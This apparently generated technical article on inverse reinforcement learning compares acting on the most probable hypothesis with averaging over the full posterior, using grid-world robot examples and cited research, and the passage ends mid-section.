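# The most probable hypothesis versus the full posterior in learning from demonstrations

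## How a learner forms beliefs from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task from recordings of someone who already knows how to do it. It is used mainly in robotics, because people who are good at a job often cannot program a robot to do it but can demonstrate it (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*). Some methods copy the expert's actions directly. Others try to infer the expert's aim, so that the machine can pursue it in situations the recordings don't cover.

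An inferred aim is always partly a guess, because many aims fit the same demonstrations. A learner can choose the most probable aim and treat it as certain, or it can keep every candidate aim with its probability and use them all when making decisions. Researchers have built both kinds of learner. The choice matters most when a wrong guess could do harm, for example when a robot plans a route across ground that the expert always walked around.

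### A robot on a grid

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses a task small enough to illustrate all the definitions. A robot moves over a grid of coloured tiles, one step north, south, east or west at a time. Yellow tiles recharge its battery, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry the robot off. The robot should reach a yellow tile without touching lava, and if it has stepped in water it must dry off before it recharges.

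The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (here, the tiles the robot can be on) and a set of actions (the four moves). The transition probability T(s′|s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, a robot with poor grip that tries to move north might succeed with probability 0.9 and stay put with probability 0.1. A reward function R assigns a number to each state or to each state-action pair. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

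A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. An optimal policy is one that achieves the highest expected total discounted reward from every state. A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produces while doing the task, for example when a person steers the robot from a corner of the grid to a yellow tile.

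Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the expert's behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In the classical version, the learner knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, but not the reward.

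### Three kinds of hypothesis

The candidate explanations that a learner considers make up its hypothesis class. They need not be reward functions.

A reward function for the grid might give +10 for a yellow tile, −50 for lava and −1 for anything else. Such rewards trade off against each other, so a large enough gain can outweigh a step onto lava.

A constraint set allows no such trade. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a set of state-action pairs that the expert may not or cannot use, added to a reward the learner already knows. On the grid, the known reward might be "reach a yellow tile in few steps", and the constraint set would contain every red tile. In their example, a general model of driving includes speeds up to 500 km/h, but the speed limit on a particular road forbids every state above 100 km/h.

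A task specification is a yes-or-no rule on whole trajectories, such as "reach yellow, never touch red, and after blue visit brown before yellow". A reward on tiles cannot express the last part, because whether it is good to stand on yellow depends on where the robot was earlier. To express it the designer would have to build memory into the state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two extra bits, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet. (Researchers write such rules as automata or as logical formulas.)

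### Bayes' rule for hypotheses

Write h for a hypothesis and D for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule is then

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the learner sees any demonstrations. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability that an expert with this aim, or under this constraint, would have produced these demonstrations. P(h | D) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the learner takes the demonstrations into account. The denominator P(D) is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posterior add up to one, which is why Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025) say in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* that it can generally be ignored. When the hypotheses are reward functions, which vary continuously, these probabilities become densities.

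The designer has to choose the prior. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which set out this approach for rewards, describes some options. A designer who knows nothing about the task can treat all rewards within some bounds as equally likely. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) or sharply peaked (Laplacian) prior centred on zero fits better when most states probably have negligible reward. For a planning task with a few goals and many neutral states, the paper suggests a prior for each state's reward with one peak at the low end and another at the high end.

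### Two models of the expert

The likelihood depends on a model of how the expert's aim leads to behaviour. If the model assumed a perfect expert, a single mistake would reduce the probability of the true hypothesis to zero. Both standard models therefore allow for mistakes, and assign lower probability to serious mistakes than to minor ones.

The first model comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and puts probabilities on whole trajectories. In the form that Scobee and Sastry give it, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

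P(ξ | R) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the total reward along the trajectory. Z is the sum of exp(βR) over every trajectory the expert could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser.

Suppose the expert has two routes, with total rewards of 5 and 3. The expert takes the better route 55% of the time when β = 0.1 and 88% of the time when β = 1. When β = 5, the expert takes the worse route about once in 22,000 trips. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward.

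Z, a sum over trajectories under one hypothesis, is easy to confuse with P(D) in Bayes' rule, which is a sum over hypotheses. P(D) cancels when the learner compares two hypotheses, but Z must stay in the comparison because its value differs between them.

The formula applies to worlds where each action has only one possible result. For worlds with randomness, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on what the expert does. The trajectory model also adapts easily to the other kinds of hypothesis. For a constraint set, the reward stays fixed, and every trajectory that breaks a constraint gets probability zero and drops out of Z. For a task specification, R(ξ) is 1 if the trajectory obeys the rule and 0 otherwise.

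The second model, the one that Ramachandran and Amir use, puts probabilities on single actions:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′)),

with the sum running over all actions a′ available in state s. This form is called a softmax. Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the expert can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting optimally ever after. When the robot stands next to a yellow tile, stepping onto it has a high Q*. Stepping away has a Q* only a little lower, since the robot can come back, and so the model treats the detour as a fairly common slip. A step into lava has a much lower Q*. Ramachandran and Amir write α where this formula has β, and describe it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. They also assume that the expert's policy stays the same over time, so the likelihood of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities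 of its steps.

The trajectory model and the action model can assign different probabilities to the same route even when they share a reward function. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. The trajectory model gives each route a probability of one third. Under the action model, the expert first chooses between route 3 and a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2, so route 3 gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The action model's percentages change for the trip from B to A, even though the roads are the same. So the best policy under the action model is not necessarily the most probable one.

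Ziebart and colleagues fitted the trajectory model and the action model to the GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested them on 7,403 held-out trips. The most likely route under the trajectory model matched at least 90% of the driven distance on 53.0% of trips, compared with 50.4% for the action model. The difference was small but statistically significant by their test, and it comes from a road network where each turn always leads to the same road.

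Given a model of the expert, the learner can use Bayes' rule to calculate how a demonstration should change its beliefs. Suppose again that two routes have rewards 5 and 3, with β = 1, and that the better route crosses a dark tile. The learner does not know whether the tile is forbidden, and it sees the expert take the other route. The probability of that choice is 0.12 if the tile is harmless and 1 if it is forbidden, because then only one route is allowed. The prior matters a good deal at first but little after a few such demonstrations. From a prior of 50%, the probability that the tile is forbidden rises to 89% after one demonstration and 99% after two. From a prior of 10%, it rises to 48% after one and 98% after three.

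### Ambiguity that more data cannot remove

The prior can still influence the learner's beliefs however many demonstrations it sees, because some rewards in IRL remain indistinguishable. Ng and Russell (2000) call this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

The simplest reward that fits any demonstrations is zero everywhere, because it makes every policy optimal. A less trivial example, adapted from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), gives a fixed positive reward for taking the expert's action and zero otherwise. This reward fits any deterministic expert perfectly but doesn't explain what the expert was trying to achieve. Ramachandran and Amir describe a small MDP in which the expert keeps returning to a state s1, from which the next move leads at random to s1, s2 or s3. A high reward at any one of these three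 states would explain the behaviour.

Ng and Russell worked out the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal, and the argument is short. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. The robot collects R(s) whatever it does next, so its action matters only through where it leads. The expert's policy π is therefore optimal exactly when, for every state s and every alternative action a,

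Σ T(s′|s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′),

where both sums run over next states s′ and V(s′) is the expected discounted total from s′ onwards under the expert's policy. (The lecture slides of Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this from the standard condition for optimality.) V is a linear function of the rewards. So if two reward functions pass the test, their sum passes too, and so does any positive multiple of either. One non-zero solution is enough to give infinitely many.

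An expert who makes mistakes gives more away, oddly enough. Under a softmax model, a reward of zero everywhere predicts that the expert wanders at random, and a handful of purposeful demonstrations will make that very improbable. The relative frequency of good and bad actions also carries information about how much better the good ones are. But this does not remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues study a close relative of the action model, in which the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its behaviour random, and they assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. They prove that one can pick any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

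R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

will produce precisely that policy, with v(s) as the value of each state.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. On a grid of 100 tiles with four actions, a reward for each state-action pair has 400 unknowns. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers (three per tile, since the four probabilities add up to one), so 100 unknowns remain undetermined. The learner cannot separate immediate reward from later reward, since an expert who steps east may like the step itself or what lies to the east. Rewards that depend only on the state have fewer unknowns, and Cao and colleagues give conditions under which a learner can identify them.

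A shortage of demonstrations causes a different kind of uncertainty. The learner can estimate the expert's policy by counting how often the expert took each action in each state. This estimate is rough after a few demonstrations, but it converges on the true policy if the expert keeps revisiting every state. Cao and colleagues separate this estimation from the step of inferring a reward from the policy, where the numbers v(s) remain free even when the policy is known exactly.

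Two rewards that produce the same policy give the same probability to every possible demonstration. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of their posterior probabilities therefore stays equal to the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many demonstrations the learner sees, so any preference the learner has between them comes from the prior.

More recordings of the same kind fix the shortage, but resolving the ambiguity requires recordings of a different kind. Cao and colleagues show that a learner can recover the reward up to an added constant, which doesn't affect the policy, if it also sees an expert with the same reward act under a different discount factor or in a world with sufficiently different transition probabilities.

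Rewards that share an optimal policy lead to the same behaviour while the environment stays the same, so confusing them does no harm then, but it can when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum entropy IRL to learn a single reward function from demonstrations on a simplified grid, without the water and drying tiles. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot that optimised this reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one yellow tile, the best route under the same reward ran through the lava. This is one constructed case, and they note that a different discount factor could avoid the problem, but someone would have to notice it first.

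### What to keep

Once a learner has a posterior, it can choose a single hypothesis or keep the whole distribution. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues search for the specification with the highest posterior probability, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Scobee and Sastry do the same for constraint sets, with a prior that treats all of them as equally likely. For rewards, Ramachandran and Amir argue that the posterior typically has several peaks and that the mean represents it better than the highest peak does, so they draw samples from the posterior and average them. But the mean is also a single reward function, and it may not resemble any of the rewards that were averaged. The learner could instead keep the entire posterior. This takes more computation, and whether it is worthwhile depends on what people will later want to ask.

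## Choosing one hypothesis and averaging over all of them

Written as a formula, the MAP estimate is

h_MAP = argmax P(h | D) = argmax [log P(D | h) + log P(h)],

where argmax means the h that makes the expression largest. The right-hand form uses Bayes' rule without P(D), and taking logarithms doesn't change which hypothesis comes out on top. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this form for reward functions, and defend it as less easily distorted than the mean by rewards that don't fit the expert's behaviour.

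The maximum-likelihood estimate leaves out the prior:

h_ML = argmax P(D | h).

It equals the MAP estimate when every hypothesis has the same prior probability, as *Estimation in Discrete Parameter Models* (2012) notes.

For reward functions there is also the posterior mean, which gives each state s the average of its possible rewards:

R̄(s) = Σ R(s) P(R | D),

with the sum (or, for continuous rewards, an integral) running over all reward functions R.

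A learner that marginalises does not choose a hypothesis at all. It takes a question, works out the answer f(h) under each hypothesis, and averages the answers:

E[f(h) | D] = Σ f(h) P(h | D).

For a yes-or-no question, f(h) is 1 or 0, and the average is the probability that the answer is yes. If the question is "what is the reward at s?", the average is the posterior mean of the reward at s.

Once a learner has samples from the posterior, these options can take similar amounts of computation. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes how one run of a sampler can produce both the mean reward and the MAP reward. The choice between them depends on which errors count as bad.

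### The loss behind each estimate

A loss function L(g, h) measures how bad it is to report g when the truth is h. A Bayes estimator reports the g that minimizes Σ L(g, h) P(h | D), the expected loss under the posterior.

Under 0-1 loss, the loss is 0 if the reported hypothesis is exactly right and 1 otherwise. The expected loss of reporting g is the total probability of the other hypotheses, 1 − P(g | D). This is lowest for the most probable hypothesis, so for a finite list of hypotheses, the MAP estimate is the best answer for someone who cares only about being exactly right. *A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* (2019) uses this property to define the MAP estimator.

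Squared error leads to the mean. If the unknown is a single number r with posterior mean m, then

E[(r − g)²] = Var(r) + (m − g)²,

and only the last term depends on the report g, so the best report is m. Absolute error leads to the median. Ramachandran and Amir apply both results to rewards. The best report may also lie outside the hypothesis class. For example, if the unknown is a list of probabilities that add up to one, the list of their posterior medians need not add up to one, as *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* (2014) points out.

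The case for the MAP estimate is more complicated when hypotheses are continuous, because any exact reward function then has probability zero and every report has an expected 0-1 loss of 1. The usual textbook solution is to count a report as correct if it falls within a small distance of the truth, then let that distance shrink to zero. Bassett and Deride (2016), in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, show that the best report doesn't always converge to the peak of the density when this is done. Their counterexample is a continuous density with its highest point at 0, on a very sharp spike, and flat-topped bumps at 1, 2, 3 and so on, each narrower than the last but closer to the spike in height. A small window around the spike includes its steep sides, while the same window fits on the flat top of some bump and captures more probability there. However small the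 window gets, 0 is never the best place for it. The density is contrived, and Bassett and Deride give a condition that rules such cases out.

A robot usually has to act, though, and reporting a hypothesis is only a step on the way. Write L(a, h) for the cost of action a when h is true. The best action is

a* = argmin Σ L(a, h) P(h | D),

where argmin picks the action with the smallest value and the sum runs over the whole posterior. Carpenter (2020) gives the same rule in terms of utility, and warns that one can't simply plug a point estimate into it because utility is generally not linear in the unknowns.

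This rule does not use the most probable hypothesis. Few people would want a robot to plan with the loss that yields the MAP estimate, because it penalizes every wrong map of forbidden tiles equally. A map with one irrelevant mistake is as bad as one that is wrong everywhere, and overlooking lava is no worse than marking lava where there is none.

### A red tile and ten grey ones

Suppose an expert can reach a goal by a 4-step route over a red tile or by a 6-step detour. Each step has a reward of −1, except the final move onto the goal, which has a reward of 0 and is not included in the step counts. Ten grey tiles lie on neither route. Each of these eleven coloured tiles is forbidden with prior probability 0.2, independently of the others. The expert follows the trajectory model with β = 1 and never enters a forbidden tile.

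A hypothesis here is a complete map, which marks each coloured tile as forbidden or allowed. There are 2^11 = 2,048 such maps.

If the red tile is allowed, the expert takes the detour with probability

e^−6 / (e^−4 + e^−6) = 0.12.

If it is forbidden, the expert takes the detour for certain. One detour therefore raises the probability that red is forbidden from 0.2 to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12) = 0.68,

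and a second detour raises it to 0.95. The grey tiles stay at 0.2, because neither route would have crossed them whatever their status.

After two detours the most probable map has red forbidden and all ten grey tiles allowed. Its probability is 0.95 × 0.8^10, or about 10%. Each of the ten maps that add one forbidden grey tile has a probability of about 2.5%, so together those ten are already more probable than the MAP map. (Maximum likelihood cannot choose a map at all here. All 1,024 maps with red forbidden explain the two detours equally well.)

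Now suppose the robot has a different errand and can take either a 5-step route that crosses five of the grey tiles or a 9-step route known to be safe. The short route is safe under the MAP map. Under the posterior, the probability that it is safe is only 0.8^5 = 0.33, because all five tiles must be allowed.

To compare the routes, we need a penalty H, measured in steps, for entering forbidden ground. We assume it applies once per trip if the robot touches any forbidden tile.

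| Case | Posterior probability | Cost of crossing | Cost of the safe route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five grey tiles allowed | 0.33 | 5 | 9 |
| At least one forbidden | 0.67 | 5 + H | 9 |
| Average over the posterior | | 5 + 0.67H | 9 |
| MAP map only | | 5 | 9 |

Crossing is better only if 5 + 0.67H is less than 9, which means the penalty H for a hazard must be less than about 6 steps. (If the penalty applied to each forbidden tile separately, the robot could expect to meet one on average, and the limit would be 4 steps.) With a penalty of 100 steps, the expected total for crossing is 72 steps. A robot that acts on the MAP map crosses whatever the penalty is, because H never enters its calculation, so raising the penalty, the obvious way to make a robot more careful, would have no effect on this errand.

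The prior for the grey tiles also has little effect on the MAP robot. If the designer had set each grey tile's prior probability of being forbidden at 0.01, the five-tile route would have been safe with probability 0.95. With a prior of 0.49, the route's probability of being safe would have been only 0.03. The MAP map is the same in both cases because each grey tile is more likely to be allowed than forbidden.

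This also means that the posterior probability of 0.33 is only as good as the designer's prior of 0.2, because the expert provided no evidence about grey tiles. With a prior of 0.02, the route would be safe with probability 0.90, and crossing would be worthwhile for a penalty of up to about 42 steps. Averaging can't correct a badly chosen prior, but it does let someone see that the decision depends on it.

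### A different single map

One possible fix is to choose a more suitable map. Bioinformatics researchers face a similar problem when they predict how an RNA molecule folds, because the prediction is a long list of yes-or-no answers about which parts pair up. In *Generalized Centroid Estimators in Bioinformatics*, Hamada, Kiryu and colleagues (2011) point out that the most probable solution maximises the chance of being exactly right, but that this chance is extremely small in large spaces. Similarly, if the grid had fifty grey tiles instead of ten, the probability of the MAP map would drop from 10% to about 1 in 74,000, although the errand over five of them would be just as dangerous.

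Carvalho and Lawrence (2008), in *Centroid estimation in discrete high-dimensional spaces with applications in biology*, argue that the traditional reasons for preferring the most likely solution do not apply to such problems. Their alternative, the centroid estimator, minimises the expected number of wrong entries. On the grid, where each tile can be marked separately, it marks a tile as forbidden if its own probability of being forbidden is above 0.5. The red tile's probability is above 0.5 and the grey tiles' probabilities are not, so the centroid is the same map as before.

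Hamada and colleagues generalise the centroid so that correct positive and correct negative answers can have different weights. If correctly marking a forbidden tile is worth k times as much as correctly clearing an allowed one, the best map marks every tile for which kp > 1 − p, where p is the probability that the tile is forbidden. The grey tiles have p = 0.2, so once k exceeds 4 the map marks all ten as forbidden, even though the posterior probability of that map is about one in ten million. The robot then avoids the dangerous crossing, but it also turns down a route that saves 4 steps by crossing a single grey tile, which would be worth taking for any penalty up to 20 steps for entering a forbidden tile.

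A designer can build some caution into a single map, but has to fix the trade-off before knowing which routes the robot will choose between.

### When the MAP estimate leads to the right action

The MAP map can be good enough to act on even though its probability is only 10%. Suppose the robot repeats the expert's trip. Red is forbidden in the MAP map and in the other maps that, together with it, make up 95% of the posterior. These maps disagree about grey tiles, but those don't matter on this trip. Crossing red saves 2 steps and carries an expected penalty of 0.95H, so a robot that averages over the posterior detours whenever H is above about 2.1. A robot that uses only the MAP map detours whenever H is above 2, so the two act differently only when H is between 2 and about 2.1.

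In general, let q be the total probability of the hypotheses under which the MAP action is better than the alternative. Let m be its average advantage under those hypotheses, and l its average disadvantage under the rest. The MAP action is the better of the two exactly when

q × m ≥ (1 − q) × l.

On the expert's own trip, q is 0.95. On the errand over the grey tiles, q is 0.33, m is 4 steps and l is H − 4, which gives the same limit of about 6 steps as before. The probability of the MAP hypothesis matters only because it is part of q. If it is close to 1, so is q, and the MAP action is right unless l is far larger than m. If every plausible hypothesis recommends the same action, q is close to 1 even when the MAP hypothesis is improbable.

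A single reward function is enough to find the policy with the lowest expected loss, but that function is the posterior mean, not the most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimizes expected loss, where loss is the gap between a policy's value and the best value possible under the expert's true reward. The proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. To calculate it, we multiply each state's reward by the expected discounted number of visits to that state, then add the results. A policy's average value over the posterior is therefore its value under the mean reward.

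A small example shows how using the mean reward differs from using the MAP reward. A trip can end on tile A or tile B. One reward function, with probability 0.4, gives A a reward of 10, and two others, with probability 0.3 each, give it −20. All three give B a reward of 4. A robot using the MAP reward goes to A, where the mean reward is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. If it uses the mean reward instead, it goes to B, where the mean is 4. No hypothesis gives A a reward of −8, but that doesn't matter for this decision.

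Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for a family of ways to combine the losses at different starting states. Their argument works for the simple sum but not for, say, the square root of the sum of squares, because that is not linear. Under such a measure, a policy whose losses all occur under one hypothesis can score better than one whose losses occur under different hypotheses, even when both have the same expected loss at every state.

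The MAP reward gives the same action as the mean reward when the two coincide, for example when the posterior is a symmetric bell curve. They may also differ and still have the same optimal policy. But the theorem covers only decisions about expected reward. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) describe methods that optimise for the mean or the MAP reward as risk-neutral, and warn that ignoring risk completely can produce unsafe policies. The mean reward of −8 at tile A could come from a small harm that is certain or from a 60% chance of a larger one, so anyone who wants to know the chance of harm needs the posterior.

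### Averaging over rules that have no average

A task specification can be written as an automaton, a diagram of states connected by arrows that reads a trajectory step by step and then accepts or rejects it. There is no sensible way to average several of these diagrams, but we can average their results on any given trajectory.

Take the robot that had to recharge on a yellow tile, and suppose three rules remain after the demonstrations:

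| Rule | Posterior probability | Blue, then yellow | Blue, brown, then yellow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach yellow, never touch red | 0.40 | accepts | accepts |
| The same, and after blue visit brown before yellow | 0.35 | rejects | accepts |
| Reach yellow, never touch red or blue | 0.25 | rejects | rejects |

The MAP rule, in the top row, accepts a robot that recharges while wet. But the probability that this is acceptable is only 0.40, because the other two rules both reject it, though they disagree about much else. If the robot dries off on a brown tile first, the probability rises to 0.75.

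Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues keep only the top rule, but the posterior can be used to answer questions of this kind too. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) infers rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and in which order. Besides examining the most probable formulas, it reports the expected number of correct and extra ordering requirements under the posterior. In one scenario, where an agent visits points of interest and avoids threats, ten or more training examples were enough to put the true formula among the five most probable candidates, but a learner that kept only the top candidate would lose the true formula whenever it ranked second to fifth.

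For automata, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) relies on a component that takes paths labelled as acceptable or unacceptable and returns a probability distribution over candidate tasks, so one can average the answers of several automata using the distribution it already provides.

### A peak that moves

When the hypotheses are a finite list of maps or automata, the most probable one stays the same however the designer writes them down. Rewards are continuous, so their posterior is a density, and its highest point depends on the scale used to describe the rewards.

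For example, suppose the designer no longer assumes that each grey tile is forbidden with probability 0.2. Instead, the designer assumes that a share θ of all grey tiles is forbidden, and that every value of θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Someone inspects five grey tiles and finds one forbidden. The posterior density of θ is then proportional to θ(1 − θ)^4. This is a Beta(2, 5) distribution, which peaks at 1/5, or 0.20.

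Many programs would store θ as its log-odds, α = log(θ/(1 − θ)), because α can take any value and is easier to optimise. Changing the scale stretches some ranges and squeezes others. To keep the probability of every range the same, we multiply the density by the Jacobian, the rate at which θ changes with α, which is θ(1 − θ). The density of α is then proportional to θ²(1 − θ)^5, which peaks at θ = 2/7, or about 0.29. The MAP estimate of the share of forbidden tiles has gone up by almost half, even though the prior beliefs and the data haven't changed.

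The difference affects the robot's decisions. The table compares a learner that plugs in a peak with one that averages over all the hypotheses, for the next grey tile and for a route over five more.

| Method | Next tile is forbidden | Five more tiles are all allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak on the probability scale | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Peak on the log-odds scale | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average over the posterior, on either scale | 0.29 | 0.27 |

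The log-odds peak equals the posterior mean of θ, so it gives the right answer for one tile but not for five. The chance that five tiles are all allowed is (1 − θ)^5, and averaging this over the posterior gives a different result from evaluating it at the posterior mean. Carpenter warns about this non-linearity, which affects the mean as much as the mode.

Bob Carpenter runs the same comparison in a case study for Stan, a statistical programming language, using simulated data with four successes in ten trials. The MAP estimate of the success rate moves from 0.40 to 0.417 when the program switches to log-odds, while the posterior mean is about 0.42 both times. The maximum-likelihood estimate doesn't depend on the scale, because a likelihood is not a density over hypotheses and needs no Jacobian. Carpenter concludes that posterior modes are side effects of the parameterisation and not true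 Bayesian quantities.

The way parameters are described can change the MAP estimate more when there are more of them. In *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023), a model fits a curve by adding up many bell-shaped pieces, each with its own weight. The MAP estimate favours small weights under the original description. Describing the model with inverted weights makes the estimate favour non-zero weights, and the fitted curve becomes less smooth. A designer of an IRL system faces the same choice when deciding whether to store the cost of lava as a number or as its logarithm.

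Jermyn (2005), in *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds*, explains the paradox by what the peak of a density represents. Every single point has probability zero, so the peak marks the tiny cell most likely to contain the truth when all cells have equal size on the chosen scale. Cells that are equal on one scale can be unequal on another, so changing the scale can move the peak. Jermyn's example is a bell-shaped density in the plane, proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)). In rectangular coordinates it peaks at the origin. In polar coordinates, which use distance and angle, the density of the distance r is proportional to r exp(−r²), and the peak lies on a circle of radius about 0.71.

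The mean can also change with the coordinates, as Jermyn notes of squared-error estimates. In the Beta example, the average log-odds is −1.08, which converts back to a share of 0.25 instead of 0.29. The average answer to a definite question, such as whether the next tile is forbidden, stays the same in any coordinates.

A MAP estimate can be defined so that it doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of parametrization. Jermyn measures the size of the cells with a notion of distance taken from the model itself, and *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (2021) proposes an invariant estimate based on similar geometry. With a standard prior meant to express complete ignorance, Jermyn's version reduces to maximum likelihood. Both proposals are meant for situations where nobody knows the real loss. Jermyn says the problem doesn't arise if circumstances dictate the loss.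 Circumstances dictate the loss for a robot that is given the penalty for a hazard and the length of each route.

### What a single hypothesis leaves out

The errors in these examples occur because a point estimate discards the spread of the posterior, its separate peaks, the correlations between its parts, and the combined probability of many alternatives that are each unlikely.

With a uniform prior, the posterior for θ peaks at 0.20 whether one of five inspected tiles is forbidden or twenty of a hundred. After five inspections, there is still an 11% chance that more than half of all grey tiles are forbidden. After a hundred, the chance is less than one in a million. A learner that stores only the estimate 0.20 can't tell whether further inspections would be worthwhile.

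A posterior may have several peaks when a demonstration has several different explanations. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of a person who places a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. If someone then moves the cup, the right place for the vase depends on which explanation is correct. The MAP estimate keeps one explanation and leaves no sign of the others. Averaging the positions that fit each explanation could put the vase halfway between the centre and the cup, where the person may not want it.

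Correlations can matter even when the learner has the right probability for every tile. Suppose each of five grey tiles is forbidden with probability 0.2. If the tiles are independent, a route over all five is safe with probability 0.33. If they are all the same kind of ground, so all or none are forbidden, the route is safe with probability 0.8. If exactly one is forbidden, the route is certainly unsafe. The 5-step crossing is better than the 9-step route only if the penalty for an unsafe crossing is below about 6 steps in the first case, 20 in the second and 4 in the third. So a table of marginal probabilities, one per tile, cannot fully replace the posterior either.

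Unlikely alternatives can together outweigh the most probable hypothesis. The MAP map has no forbidden tiles among the original ten grey ones. Any particular map with exactly two forbidden grey tiles is only a sixteenth as probable, but there are 45 ways to choose the two, so the chance of exactly two is 30%, against 11% for none. Two is the most probable number of forbidden grey tiles.

*Measuring Global Credibility with Application to Local Sequence Alignment* suggests a way to report how far the truth may lie from a chosen solution. Its credibility limit is the smallest number of entries such that solutions differing from the chosen one in at most that many entries hold a given share of the posterior. For the MAP map after two detours, the 95% limit is four tiles out of eleven. A user can tell from this that the map probably contains mistakes, but not which routes they affect. A hundred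 maps drawn at random from the posterior would be more useful, because the user could count how many of them put a forbidden tile on the route in question.

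## The case for the most probable reward

Ramachandran and Amir chose the posterior mean as their estimate of the expert's reward. In 2011 Choi and Kim argued that the mean can lead a robot to contradict the behaviour it learned from, and that the most probable reward usually does not. The argument spread, and the 2016 survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* repeats it without objection.

### How a mean can contradict the expert

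Choi and Kim start from the set of rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal, which they call the reward optimality region. Linear inequalities like those of Ng and Russell define its boundary. A perfect expert with a reward outside the region would act differently in at least one state. But the softmax model allows for mistakes, so it gives those rewards some probability too.

The posterior mean averages over every reward, inside and outside the region. If the rewards outside have enough total probability, they pull the mean across the boundary, and a robot that optimises the mean reward then does something the expert did not do. The mode, or MAP estimate, depends only on where the density is highest, so a large number of improbable rewards can't move it. Rewards inside the region explain the behaviour better, so the peak usually lies there. Choi and Kim conclude that the MAP estimate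 is more robust. They claim only a general tendency, since a prior with a sharp peak in the wrong place could put the mode outside the region.

Their example has five states in a row, s1 to s5, and a discount factor of 0.9. Action a1 moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4. Action a2 always returns to s1. The true rewards are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the expert does best by choosing a1 everywhere to move towards s5. The learner sees the optimal action in every state and knows that the three middle rewards are 0. It must infer R(s1) and R(s5), which lie between 0 and 1.

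Choi and Kim first use Gaussian priors with variance 1, centred on 0.1 for s1 and on 1 for s5. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward then chooses a2 in s1, where the expert chose a1. With a uniform prior, this policy chooses a2 in s2 as well. The optimal policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's under both priors.

If a robot stays put when it tries to move off either end, choosing a1 forever from s1 is worth 2.74R(s1) + 1.87R(s5). Choosing a2 forever is worth 10R(s1), because the robot never leaves s1 and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. So a1 is the right choice in s1 only if R(s1) is below about 0.26 times R(s5). Under the true rewards, a1 is worth 2.14 and a2 is worth 1. A robot that starts in s1 and follows the posterior mean therefore loses more than half the value it could have had.

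### Earlier methods as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim also show that several established IRL methods were already computing MAP estimates, in a sense. These methods search for the reward with the best score, and the score combines fit to the demonstrations with a preference for some rewards over others. The log posterior has the same two parts. Choi and Kim generalise the likelihood to exp(βf(D, R)), where f can be any measure of how well reward R fits the demonstrations D. The MAP estimate then maximises

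βf(D, R) + log P(R).

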